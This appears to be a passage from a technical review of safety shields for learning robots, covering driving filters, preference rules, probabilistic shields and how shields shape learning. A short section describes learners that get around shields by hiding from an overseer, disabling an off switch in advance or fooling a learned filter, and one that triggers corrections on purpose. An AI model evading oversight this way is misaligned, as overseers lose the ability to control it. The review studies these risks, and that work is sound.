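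Both filters used the same neural network to estimate how safe the car was. Like the language-guided filter of Tabbara and colleagues, the network learned the smallest margin that would occur with the best possible driving from then on. The margin here is the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever is smaller. V(x) is the smallest future margin starting from state x, and Q(x, u) is the same quantity if the driver first takes action u.

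The last-resort filter leaves the driver alone until V(x) falls to zero. It then ignores the driver and applies the safest steering, throttle and braking it has learned. The smooth filter picks the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies:

Q(x, u) ≥ γ V(x)

With γ = 0.7, each action must preserve at least 70% of the margin. If a driver uses up a 10 m margin as fast as the rule allows, it shrinks to 7 m, 4.9 m and 3.4 m in successive steps. The filter makes 30 corrections a second, so it intervenes only a fraction of a second before the last-resort filter would, but this is enough to spread the braking over several steps.

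Everyone first drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with their assigned filter or none, and finally for another five without help. In the second session, all participants knew they might be getting help, but not which kind. Arrows on the screen showed each correction. The table compares results from the second session and lists only statistically significant differences.

| | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with last-resort filter |
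|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | fewer | no clear difference |
| Jerk | no clear difference | less |
| Felt control over the car | no clear difference | more |
| Felt smoothness | no clear difference | smoother |
| Satisfaction | higher | higher |
| Trust in the assistant | higher | no clear difference |

Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures. Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the track, and collisions with the other car did not differ significantly between the groups.

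The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. But its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the researchers' scale), and drivers felt more in control. Counting interventions is therefore a poor way to judge how intrusive a shield is. Many small corrections by a robot may bother people less than a few large ones.

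Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter did not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with driving unaided, but their data support this only weakly. The unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and with 25 to 29 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of control. The trust comparison is also unusual because the unassisted drivers were rating an assistant that did not exist. They rated it more predictable than the last-resort filter, but answers to the two questions about predictability were so inconsistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.175) that this result means little.

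Drivers may also have come to depend on the help. In the last session, both groups that had used a filter drove slower laps than before, while the unassisted drivers kept improving. These differences were not statistically significant.

The findings about control apply mainly to people who steer a machine, such as a drone or a powered wheelchair. Someone standing next to a learning robot does not lose control when a shield corrects it, but they would see the jerks, and sudden movements made the four-legged robot in *Safe Spot* seem less safe. Researchers could test whether the smooth filter's advantage carries over by running both filters on the same learning arm and asking the people beside it to compare them.

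### Adjusting the strength and leaving the limit alone

The setting γ is a promising one to adjust to personal preference because it changes how the filter intervenes without moving the limit. If the estimate of V is correct, any γ from 0 up to but not including 1 keeps the car within the same safe region. Using people's ratings to set a minimum distance does move the limit, and can bring the robot too close.

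Oh and colleagues chose 0.7 after trying the filter themselves, then tested ten values from 0 to 0.9 with a program driving instead of a person. Higher values made the driving smoother but changed the driver's input more. When the researchers gave equal weight to abrupt changes in input, jerk and the size of the corrections, 0.7 scored best. Someone who gets carsick might prefer a higher value, and an experienced racing driver might prefer a lower one.

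In practice, a low γ may carry some risk because the network only estimates V. It lets the car use up most of its margin in a single step, which leaves less room for estimation errors. These errors led to unsatisfactory safety when the program searched all possible actions for the one closest to the driver's, so Oh and colleagues restricted the search to mixtures of the driver's action and the safest action the program had learned.

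The system that Zhang and Tron presented in July 2026, in which a drone operator marks where warning forces should have been stronger or weaker, adjusts similar settings automatically. It calculates the force on the control stick from a control barrier function. Let h be the drone's distance from the edge of the safe region, h′ the rate at which it changes, and h″ its acceleration. A safe command must satisfy:

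h″ ≥ −k₁h − k₂h′

The force is proportional to the difference between the operator's command and the nearest safe one, and k₁ and k₂ determine when it begins and how strong it is. Suppose the drone is 2 m from the edge, approaching at 1 m/s, and the operator is holding that speed. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the right-hand side is −2 + 2 = 0, so the command is just acceptable and there is no force. Raising k₂ to 3 makes the right-hand side 1, so braking at 1 m/s² is required and the operator feels a push. With k₁ = k₂ = 2, the right-hand side is −2, and the drone could speed up towards the obstacle without the operator feeling any force.

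The system chooses k₁ and k₂ for the operator. It fits a smooth curve between the operator's markings, then searches for the values that come closest to the forces they wanted. It can also learn separate values for different kinds of object, so that someone can ask for strong warnings near cars and weak ones near trees. In the simulated flight, using separate values for the two most relevant kinds of object reduced the error by the 23.1% mentioned earlier, but using one pair of values for everything already reduced it by 19.4%. Most of the error remained, partly because a few fixed values cannot reproduce wishes that changed from moment to moment.

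The system requires k₁ and k₂ to be positive and not too large, which is enough for a warning that the operator can ignore. A shield that overrides commands would need a stricter condition. With k₁ = k₂ = 2, a drone that followed the rule exactly from the position above would overshoot the edge by about 9 cm before coming back. Requiring k₂² ≥ 4k₁ prevents this kind of overshoot, provided the drone is not already approaching too fast when the shield takes over. A program could learn a person's preferred values within that range while keeping the limit intact.

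Zhang and Tron have not yet run their full user study, which will measure how much effort the marking takes, how demanding people find it, and how usable the procedure is.

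## Which preferences a shield can enforce

A shield can enforce a house rule as strictly as a rule about collisions if the house rule has a suitable form. The systems described so far handle five forms of preference.

| Form of preference | What the robot needs | What the shield guarantees | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured action ("keep north") | A preferred action for every state, and Q-values | The preferred action is safe and never displaces one with a higher Q-value | Two table look-ups per step |
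| Numeric threshold ("stop 1.2 m from me") | A sensor for the quantity, its largest error, and the robot's braking ability | The limit holds while people and sensors stay within the assumed bounds | About half a millisecond per check for a robot arm |
| Forbidden place ("stay off the carpet") | A map, or a camera that recognises what the word refers to | The robot never enters, if it has located the place and the shield looks far enough ahead | Under a second in advance for a few hundred states, or about 10 ms per step with a camera-based filter |
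| Substitution ("mayonnaise if there is no ketchup") | A list of what is in the kitchen and of the actions the robot can perform | The failing action never runs, but the substitute may fail too | A check one move ahead |
| Ordered rule ("after ringing, wait two steps") | A model of everything that can happen, and a memory of earlier events | Every step complies, whatever the modelled world does | Up to doubly exponential in the length of the formula, in advance |

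The favoured action takes the least work but has the weakest guarantee, because Angelopoulos and colleagues let the learner's estimates overrule it. The ordered rule has the strongest guarantee, but someone must build the model first.

A threshold must also concern something the robot controls. If a person walks towards a robot at 2 m/s and the robot can drive at most 1 m/s, no shield can keep them two metres apart. But a shield can enforce "Do not drive closer to me than two metres", because that rule is about the robot's own movements.

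### "Visit me every day"

Computer scientists distinguish safety rules, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness rules, which require that something good eventually happens. "Keep coming to see me" and "eventually visit every desk" are liveness rules. No finite sequence of actions can break them, because the robot could still make the visit later, so an ordinary shield has no action to block.

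The wish that a robot visit a room becomes a safety specification when "every day" is added, because a day without a visit breaks the rule for good at midnight. A shield can enforce it if the robot's state includes a clock and a record of whether it has visited that day. In a building of 200 squares, a clock that counts minutes and a yes-or-no record give 200 × 1,440 × 2 = 576,000 states. If the room is four minutes away, the shield leaves the robot alone until 23:56 and then allows only moves towards the room. This is minimal interference, but few people want a visit at midnight, so the rule should probably require one between two and four in the afternoon.

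If the resident can keep the door shut, a shield that treats the environment as an opponent cannot guarantee the visit, because it must allow for a door that never opens. The rule therefore needs an assumption, such as "if the door is open for at least ten minutes".

For the version without a deadline, *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that enforces liveness. It works on a trained policy that picks actions at random according to learned probabilities. The shield requires a map of which states can follow which, but not the probabilities of those transitions or their rewards. From this map, an algorithm identifies which actions the robot must never take, which it must eventually stop taking, and which it must take again and again if it keeps passing the places where they are available. For a visit, the turn into the resident's corridor would belong to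 the last group.

Each time the robot passes the turn without taking it, the shield adds γ to the turn's probability (this γ is not the discount factor). It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ. Suppose the policy takes the turn 20% of the time and otherwise goes straight on, with γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1. After one missed turn, the probability of turning is 0.7/1.5, or 47%. After four, it is 2.2/3, or 73%. After 14, the probability of going straight on has fallen to 0.8/8 = 0.1, so the shield removes that action and the robot has to turn. The count then starts again. With γ = 0.05, the robot could miss the turn 140 times before it had to take it.

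A user can change γ while the robot is working. Anand and colleagues suggest raising it when the battery is low and the robot must reach its charger. A resident could also adjust it to ask for more or fewer visits.

Anand and colleagues tested the shield in 383 random grid worlds, comparing it with a policy that made more random moves and so reached every square eventually. When the two earned similar rewards, the shielded robot visited the required squares much more often. It gave up more reward for these visits when the squares were far from the places where it earned reward. The researchers prove that a small enough γ keeps the average reward as close as one likes to the original, if the robot can get from any place to any other. They also state that a suitable setting ensures any chosen frequency of visits, but this can be true only up to a limit set by travel time, and they do not extend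 the claim to worlds where chance affects the result of an action. The rule with a deadline is therefore a better choice for someone who needs a visit every day.

### "Usually go left"

A shield cannot enforce the preference "usually turn left" as it stands, because even after a hundred right turns the robot can still turn left often enough later to satisfy it. The shield can enforce a stricter version, "turn right only if the last two turns were to the left." This rule sends the robot left at least two times in three, and the shield has to store only the last two turns. But the rule is rigid, so if something blocks the left corridor just after a right turn, the robot has to wait.

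One can also read the wish as a limit on probability, such as "turn right on at most 20% of trips". Probabilistic shields enforce such limits. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. They also examined what existing shields guarantee and built better ones.

The usual probabilistic shield blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest action available in the same state. This doesn't guarantee a limit on overall risk, because the small risks it allows one at a time can add up. In a simulated power-management task with a limit of 1%, a shield of this type let a greedy controller reach a bad state in 48% of runs.

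To guarantee that a robot stays within a risk limit, a shield must assume something about how the robot would have behaved on the paths it did not take. An optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour. It never interferes with a policy that stays within the limit, but it can let the robot exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour and keeps the robot within the limit, but in the tests it allowed the robot no more freedom than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.

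Heck and colleagues allow more behavior by starting from that strict shield and adding permissions one at a time. They add a permission only if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the earlier example of two corridors, each with a shortcut through the quiet room and a limit of 50%, the shield allows the first shortcut the robot tries and blocks the other. Because the order determines which shortcut is allowed, a person who minds one more than the other should choose the order.

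A shield that learns permissions while the robot works must add them only at the end of a trip. If it added them during the trip, it would permit whichever shortcut the robot had reached, and the robot could enter the quiet room every time.

In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit on risk, the strict shield accepted 21% of a greedy controller's choices. A shield built up from recorded runs accepted 66% and kept the risk at 20%, but it brought no gain for a controller that acted at random. The new shields answered at least 700 queries a second and needed less than 500 MB of extra memory, but they require a complete model, including the probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that builds its model from the robot's own experience. The robot must sometimes try actions that the current shield forbids to gather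 that experience, so it is less safe while it learns.

A person choosing such a limit should know what it means in practice. A robot with a 20% chance of turning right on each trip will turn right on four or more trips in about one out of every eight sets of ten. In Pranger and Könighofer's tests on a slippery grid next to lava, the choice between limits of 1% and 0.1% also determined how far from the edge the robot had to stay.

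### "Be quick but gentle"

A preference for a robot that is both gentle and quick involves a trade-off. A firmer touch may be welcome if it saves a minute but unwelcome if it saves only a second. A shield cannot enforce this preference as stated, because no single movement violates it. A programmer can replace the wish for gentleness with a limit, such as a maximum force of 10 newtons, and let the robot learn to be quick within it. But a robot that learns only to be quick will press with nearly 10 newtons whenever that saves any time.

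To keep the trade-off itself, the programmer has to put it into the reward. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person, does this. Its reward accounts for the person's preferred ranges of contact force and speed, and it includes a penalty for each new contact after the first touch, to discourage poking. These three terms together make up 40% to 50% of the largest reward available per step, divided in proportion to the weight each is given. If the total is 0.4 and someone cares twice as much about force as about either of the others, force accounts for 0.2 and speed and contacts for 0.1 each. The robot also receives the preferences as input, so a single policy can learn to behave differently for someone who wants speed and someone who wants a light touch.

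### "Don't hover"

A shield can enforce a wish for personal space only after someone has made it measurable, for example as "do not stay within 1.5 m of me for more than ten seconds unless I have called you". The shield needs a timer to enforce this rule. If leaving takes three seconds, the shield must start moving the robot away after seven. It also needs some assumption about how the person will behave, because they could otherwise force a violation by following the robot or standing in the only doorway.

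The hard part is choosing which quantities to limit and where to set the limits. Someone might not mind a robot wiping the table beside them, yet feel watched by one that stands three metres away and faces them. A rule that set a minimum distance would reliably block the wiping and allow the behaviour that bothers them.

The rule also depends on recognising the person who made it. An ordinary shield needs a yes or a no, while a camera may be only 80% sure. Wen-Chi Yang describes a shield that uses such probabilities directly in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). The example is a self-driving car whose policy accelerates with probability 0.5. The camera reports an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and a rule written by the programmer gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 =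 0.28. The shield calculates this for every action and averages the results, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, which gives 0.592. It then adjusts each action's probability:

new π(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe)

The probability of accelerating falls to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.592 = 0.24, and that of braking rises from 0.10 to 0.17. The overall risk of a crash drops from 41% to 24%.

If "crash" were replaced with "disturbs a sleeper", the same calculation would keep a robot away from a bed more often the more likely it was, based on the camera's images, that somebody was in it. This suits a soft preference but not a hard constraint, since the car still accelerates about one time in four. The calculation also has no effect on a policy that always picks the same action. If the car accelerates with probability 1, both safety values are 0.28 and the probability stays at 1. In tests on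 Atari games, agents with this shield were safer and earned more reward than those with a yes-or-no shield. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) cites a later use of such shields in the video game *MiniHack*.

### Two people who want opposite things

Suppose a robot has to pass a fork in a corridor. Anna wants it never to take the left branch, and Ben wants it never to take the right. A shield can enforce either rule but not both. A program can detect this conflict before the robot sets off.

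Corsi and colleagues' method includes such a check. It computes a separate shield for each simple rule in advance and combines the shields when the rules come into force. The combined shield allows an action only if every active shield allows it. At the fork, Anna's shield allows only right and Ben's only left, so no action remains if the corridor is too narrow to stop or turn in. The algorithm then deletes states, starting from the fork, as it does when building a single shield. The rules conflict if it deletes the robot's current position. Otherwise, the robot can obey all the rules from there and will always have a permitted move.

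A robot can pass this test without being useful. If it is allowed to stand still, it can satisfy Anna and Ben by never leaving the mail room. The program can detect that their wishes make deliveries impossible only if it also checks a liveness rule, such as "keep delivering the post".

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that combine both kinds. The rules have the form "if the assumptions about the environment keep being met, the robot keeps meeting its goals", which could express the visit that depends on an open door. When the shield detects that an assumption has failed, a program revises the rules, weakening the robot's goals only if they can't be kept achievable otherwise. In two case studies, a mine pump and the game *Seaquest*, learners with this shield followed the rules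 perfectly and earned close to the best possible reward.

However, no repair program can choose between Anna's rule and Ben's at the fork, because dropping either one is an equally small change. Before a shield can enforce the two wishes, people have to rank them or rewrite them, for instance by closing the left branch in the morning and the right branch in the afternoon.

### Rules that change while the robot works

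Corsi and colleagues designed their shields mainly for robots that discover obstacles as they go. Each of 400 squares around the robot may hold an obstacle, so preparing a shield for every combination would mean computing 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Instead, they prepared one for each square and combined the ones they needed. Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how finely they divided the space. Each update then took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. The simulated robot chose a command every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to slow down or wait for its shield.

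The same approach would suit house rules that people switch on and off, such as "not in the kitchen" and "not in the hall", but it covers only combinations of rules that somebody prepared in advance. A new kind of rule, such as waiting after ringing a doorbell, would need its own shield first.

A robot can also receive a new rule too late to obey it. If someone says "keep two metres away" to a robot one metre away, the shield for that rule permits no action. Corsi and colleagues keep the old shield in force until the robot reaches a state that the new one covers. This prevents collisions in their tests, where the obstacles stand still, because the old shield treated everything out of sight as forbidden. But the old shield does not move the robot away from the person. For a preference, the program should also give the robot the temporary goal of reaching a state that the new shield covers.

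### Learning the wish from feedback

When people can recognise what they dislike but cannot define it, a robot can learn a reward or a cost from their reactions. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which real people's feedback trained a robot that worked with or near them. The people compared, rated or corrected behaviours, or demonstrated better ones. Feedback alone was not enough to produce a good policy, so the robots often trained in simulation first. Ten of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured how safe people felt.

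The review also includes an experiment on when to ask people for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance. One group could open the rating window at any time, while the other saw it after every third delivery. The prompted group gave more ratings (9.2 per person against 5.2), but 93% of them were positive, against 78% in the other group. The ratings that people volunteered corresponded much more closely to how safe they later said they had felt.

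The prompt may explain some of this. It appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The question was whether the distance was "sufficient", and in a sense it was, since the robot always stopped before a collision. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no ratings, and a robot that relies on volunteered feedback would learn nothing from such people. The robot in the experiment did not learn from the ratings, so the result concerns the quality of the ratings, not the behaviour they would produce.

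A stop button is a natural way to volunteer feedback, but people often press it before anything has gone wrong. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model this foresight:

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected value of [c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …])

Here c₀ is the cost the person foresees at the current step, c₁ the cost one step ahead, and so on. α sets how readily they press the button, and γ sets how far ahead they look. With α = 1 and a single violation of cost 1 five steps ahead, the person has a 28% chance of stopping the robot if γ is 0.8 and a 3% chance if γ is 0.5. The learner infers the costs that best explain the stops.

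In simulation, a robot learned to avoid hazards from 100 rounds of such feedback, but the simulated teacher used the same formula the robot assumed. The researchers then asked 100 volunteers to watch recorded videos of a robot and say when they would have stopped it. In three of the four videos they report, the formula came close to the median answer for at least one value of γ. Individual answers varied, and a robot that assumed the wrong γ for its owner would put the penalty in the wrong place.

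People can also label short clips of a robot's behaviour. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Reddy, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a method in which they judge only whether a whole clip was safe. The learner marks every state in an unsafe clip as unsafe. Harmless states usually appear in safe clips too and so receive both labels, while truly unsafe states receive only the unsafe label. But if a robot always passes the same harmless doorway just before it disturbs someone, it may learn to avoid the doorway. To save effort, people label only clips that contain enough unfamiliar states. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated feedback and expect real answers to be noisier.

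### One reward learned from many people

Pooling everybody's feedback brings back the conflict between Anna and Ben, but makes it harder to notice. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) assume that each person's comparisons reflect a personal wish plus a shared penalty for unsafe behaviour. They prove that if the penalty outweighs any personal wish, a single reward learned from unlimited comparisons ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

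The same reward also reflects people's personal wishes, and a person who supplies enough of the data can determine it completely. If the robot has ten possible runs to compare, anyone who supplies more than 90% of the comparisons is guaranteed to have their full ranking adopted. A smaller share can still distort the result. In a shared house, the resident who gives feedback most often could in effect overrule the others, and there would be no rule for them to read and object to.

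Adding this reward to the reward for a new task also requires a weight, which strongly affected the results. With one weight the robot was unsafe, and with another it followed the majority's wishes but did its task poorly. Lin and Brown's method instead learns a set of skills, each matching one kind of user. A second policy then chooses among these skills to do the new task. Since every user avoided unsafe behaviour, every skill should avoid it too.

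Across six simulated environments, the two versions of this method cut violations to 3% and 2% of the level of a robot that optimised only its task. An equally weighted sum of rewards cut them to 5% and earned less task reward. In a reaching task, however, one version of the method had more violations than the sum (17% against 10%). All the comparisons came from simulated users, and violations increased when the researchers flipped some of the answers at random.

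### Ranking physical safety above preference

A shield is the better choice for a rule that must hold from the first day, that someone can state exactly, and that the robot's sensors can check. An example is "never enter the bathroom", since a robot learning this rule from stop signals would have to enter, or nearly enter, several times first. A learned reward is better for preferences that involve many small considerations and allow occasional mistakes without much harm, such as how briskly to hand over a cup.

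Most robots in homes and hospitals would need both a physical safety shield and a preference shield. Engineers compute the safety shield first. They then compute the preference shield using only the actions that the safety shield allows, so that it can never permit a dangerous one. While the robot can satisfy both sets of rules, it is limited to the actions that the preference shield allows. If it can no longer satisfy the preferences, it falls back on the safety shield alone and reports which preference it has dropped. In either case, it uses the learned reward to choose among the allowed actions.

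The shield that keeps the robot from hitting anyone should allow for the worst case, but the preference shield should make less pessimistic assumptions. Suppose a robot in a corridor can get out of a trolley's way only by stopping in the doorway of the quiet room. If the preference shield allows for every possible trolley, the robot will never use that corridor, even if a trolley comes through only once a month. The resident would probably accept an occasional stop in the doorway, so the preference shield only needs to limit the probability of one.

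Learning can also help people write rules. If a resident has stopped the robot eight times, each time while it was standing behind their chair, the robot could ask, "Should I never wait behind your chair?" If the resident agrees, a program can check the new rule against the existing ones and add it to the preference shield.

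## What a shield does to learning

A shield determines which actions a learning robot gets to try, so it affects what the robot learns. This mostly helps when the rule is about collisions, since the robot loses only trials that might have ended badly. But a house rule can also block actions that would have earned more reward.

### The price of a rule

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for bringing a cup to the living room, with a discount factor of 0.9. The quickest route goes through the bedroom and takes four moves, so its discounted reward is 0.9³ = 0.729. The hallway route takes six moves, for a discounted reward of 0.9⁵ = 0.590. If a resident tells the robot to stay out of the bedroom, its maximum discounted reward per trip falls by 0.139, or 19%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two extra moves would reduce the reward by only 2%, so the 19% reflects the programmer's choice of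 discount factor as much as any inconvenience to the resident.

Shields for physical safety often don't reduce the reward a robot can earn. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, assume that every unsafe action ends the attempt and earns the lowest possible reward. The best policy then never includes an unsafe action, so blocking unsafe actions does not rule it out. Entering the bedroom does not fit this assumption, because nothing bad happens to the robot there and it delivers the cup sooner.

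More training does not change this, because the robot's reward depends on cups and moves, not on the resident's privacy. After a thousand trips along the hallway, the Q-values reflect how long the hallway is but not why the robot uses it. If the shield's map leaves out a second bedroom, the robot will drive through it.

### What the learner records after a replacement

With a preemptive shield, the robot never proposes the bedroom, so the bedroom's entry in the Q-table keeps its starting value. With a post-posed shield, the robot may propose the bedroom, and the shield sends it to the hallway instead. The learner then updates the hallway's entry with the resulting reward. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the bedroom's entry as well.

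Under the penalty rule, the learner records a negative reward for proposing the bedroom, although the robot never entered it. If the penalty is 1 and the learner records nothing else, the learned value for the bedroom approaches −1, while the value for the hallway approaches 0.590. The robot soon stops proposing the bedroom except when it explores.

Under the credit rule, the learner records what the hallway earned as the bedroom's value. Both entries approach 0.590, so a robot that breaks ties at random keeps proposing the bedroom about half the time, and the shield keeps redirecting it. The resident sees no difference between the two robots while the shield is on.

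Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training under both rules. Under the credit rule, the robot learns to value a forbidden action as highly as its replacement, so the final policy can easily include forbidden actions. The penalty rule discourages only the forbidden actions that the robot has proposed, so the policy may still include others in states the robot rarely visited.

The evidence on which rule works better is mixed. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding another moving robot. The learner could submit a ranked list of three actions and update every rejected one, for up to four updates per move. The version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path, while the versions with penalties or only one proposed action settled on a worse one.

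In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared ways of correcting unsafe actions on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a small quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. Replacing unsafe actions worked best on average, and a penalty for each intervention improved learning further. Recording the safe action as if the learner had chosen it made learning worse when the shield replaced actions.

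The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. A pendulum needs correcting when it is about to fall, so a learner that avoids corrections also gets better at balancing. A robot that avoids corrections near a forbidden shortcut may instead learn to stay well away from the area, and so miss moves the rule allows. The size of the penalty also matters. Thumm and colleagues found that performance collapsed under a larger penalty for emergency stops. With no penalty, a robot can learn to trigger corrections on purpose, as the kitchen robot with the wrong rule did.

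### Where learning ends up

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learner can still converge when it has a shield. They treat the world and the shield as a single MDP, whose states combine the robot's situation with the shield's memory. This is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs will converge here too, to the best policy the shield allows. In the example, that policy is worth 0.590.

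The argument holds only if the learner observes the shield's memory as well as the state of the world. Otherwise its Q-values average over trips with and without a restriction. In the example of the nurse who sometimes asks for quiet, the robot might then avoid the bedroom even when it is allowed to enter. A rule that concerns only the present situation, such as "never enter the bedroom", needs no memory and so avoids this problem.

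A post-posed shield must also pick replacement actions the same way throughout training. It may pick them at random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the action the learner proposed, but those probabilities must stay fixed. They change in Preference Shielding and when a program rebuilds the shield during training.

Some rules even let the robot learn the policy that would be best without the rule. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives the example of a robot in a 4-by-4 grid that may not move right twice in a row. The robot can reach a square by a different route and then move right from it, so it can still try every action there and learn its true value. If instead the robot may move right only after two moves up, it can never move right in the bottom two rows, and it may miss the best policy. Chen derives an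 exact test for telling these two kinds of rule apart, which works when the environment is known and has no randomness.

This is useful for a temporary restriction. Chen's example is a robot with a motor fault that makes two right turns in a row risky. Once someone repairs the motor, the robot already has the best policy. A permanent house rule is different because the best policy without the rule may break it.

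The effect of a part-time rule depends on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode it, provided the robot still gets to carry out every action often enough to learn its value. Suppose the shield closes the bedroom on three trips in four, and a robot turned back at the door needs eight moves in all, worth 0.478. Heading for the bedroom then earns 0.541 on average, less than the 0.590 for going straight to the hallway. A robot trained with Q-learning still heads for the bedroom, because the algorithm values the door by the best action there, regardless of how often the shield blocks that action.

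Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, would choose the hallway. But an algorithm that adapts to a shield can also learn to get around it. Langlois and Everitt give the examples of hiding from an overseer and disabling an off switch in advance, and they cite an experiment in which a learner found inputs that fooled a learned filter. In a home, such a robot might learn to approach the bed from an angle at which its camera does not recognise the bed. Q-learning has no incentive to get around the shield, but it also never learns the rule.

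### Trials that a shield saves

Shields often speed up learning because a robot that crashes early gains little experience of the goal. In 2017 experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car with a shield learned more quickly to drive around a block, and the unshielded car was still crashing at the end. In the water-tank task, all the learners found the best policy, but those with a shield did so much faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without affecting the score. Some of the improvement in the grid worlds came from the extra updates after each rejected action rather than from removing bad trials.

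Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested shields on six grid tasks in which the robot observes only part of its situation and rarely earns rewards. In one task, a robot moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so the learner had successful trips to learn from at the start. In another task, the unshielded learner learned to stay in a corner, where nothing could catch it. It earned −100 on average, while the best policy would have earned 991.

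Their shields also blocked moves into dead ends, where the robot could no longer reach the goal. Carr and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a world made up of a dead end, a dangerous area, and a safe area that contains the goal. A robot that picks one of the three regions at random spends a third of its attempts in the safe area, while a shielded robot spends all of them there. A shield built from a house rule contains no such information about the task, and the bedroom rule directs the robot towards the longer route.

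Even in these tasks, the benefit varied. In a pursuit task, a robot acting at random reached the goal in about 1% of attempts without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield hardly improved learning. It seldom restricted the robot, and the moves it blocked would rarely have led to a collision. When the robot could observe everything, it quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, with or without a shield.

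Pranger and Könighofer report similar benefits in their 2026 experiments. In one, a robot crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. They trained it with no shield, with a shield that allowed a 1% risk of ending up in the lava, and with one that allowed 0.1%, and averaged five runs of each. Both shielded robots earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded robot eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the other experiment, a patrolling opponent tries to catch the robot. The robot whose shield allowed no risk quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

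### Trials that a shield prevents

These shields had accurate models, but a shield that has to learn its model during training may block safe actions because the robot has little experience of them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this effect in five simulated environments, repeating each run 100 times. The shield starts with a map of where each move can lead, but not how likely each result is. It estimates those probabilities from the robot's experience and updates itself every 1,000 attempts. It normally blocks an action unless the robot has at least a 95% chance of staying safe over a set number of moves.

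In one environment, the robot earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows how the final policy performed as the shield looked further ahead, along with two comparisons.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Learned, looking 6 moves ahead | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| Learned, 25 moves | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| Learned, 50 moves | 19.4 | 13.2% |
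| Learned, 100 moves | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| Learned, 200 moves | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |

The last row lets us divide the lost reward into two parts. Going from no shield to one with the true probabilities lowers the reward by 10.5, which is the loss due to the rule itself. The learned shield that looks 100 moves ahead is about equally safe but lowers the reward by another 11.6, which is the loss due to not knowing the probabilities. If a resident complains that a robot has become slow since it started following a rule, the slowness may come mostly from not knowing the probabilities.

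Once it has found one acceptable route, the learned shield can also block the alternatives because it has little data about them, so the robot never collects any. This resembles the fork at which Preference Shielding kept the robot on the detour. To solve this, the researchers let the robot ignore the shield on its exploratory moves, which make up 5% of the total. When they confined exploration to allowed actions, the robot missed better routes in two of the five environments. But ignoring the shield is unacceptable for a rule like "never enter the bedroom", because the robot would sometimes enter the bedroom while exploring.

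More frequent updates sometimes lowered the reward. Each update changes which actions are available, and in three environments the reward dropped temporarily while the policy adapted. In the gravity task, updating every 250 attempts gave a reward of −2.3 with no unsafe attempts, while updating every 2,000 gave a reward of 12.9 with 8.2% of attempts unsafe.

One alternative is to collect the data before training. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw samples from a simulator, calculate a range for each unknown probability, and build the shield for the worst values within these ranges. They tested it on a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and *Pacman*, taking 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples the robot was safe but earned less reward, and with many it nearly matched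 a robot whose shield had the true probabilities. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement.

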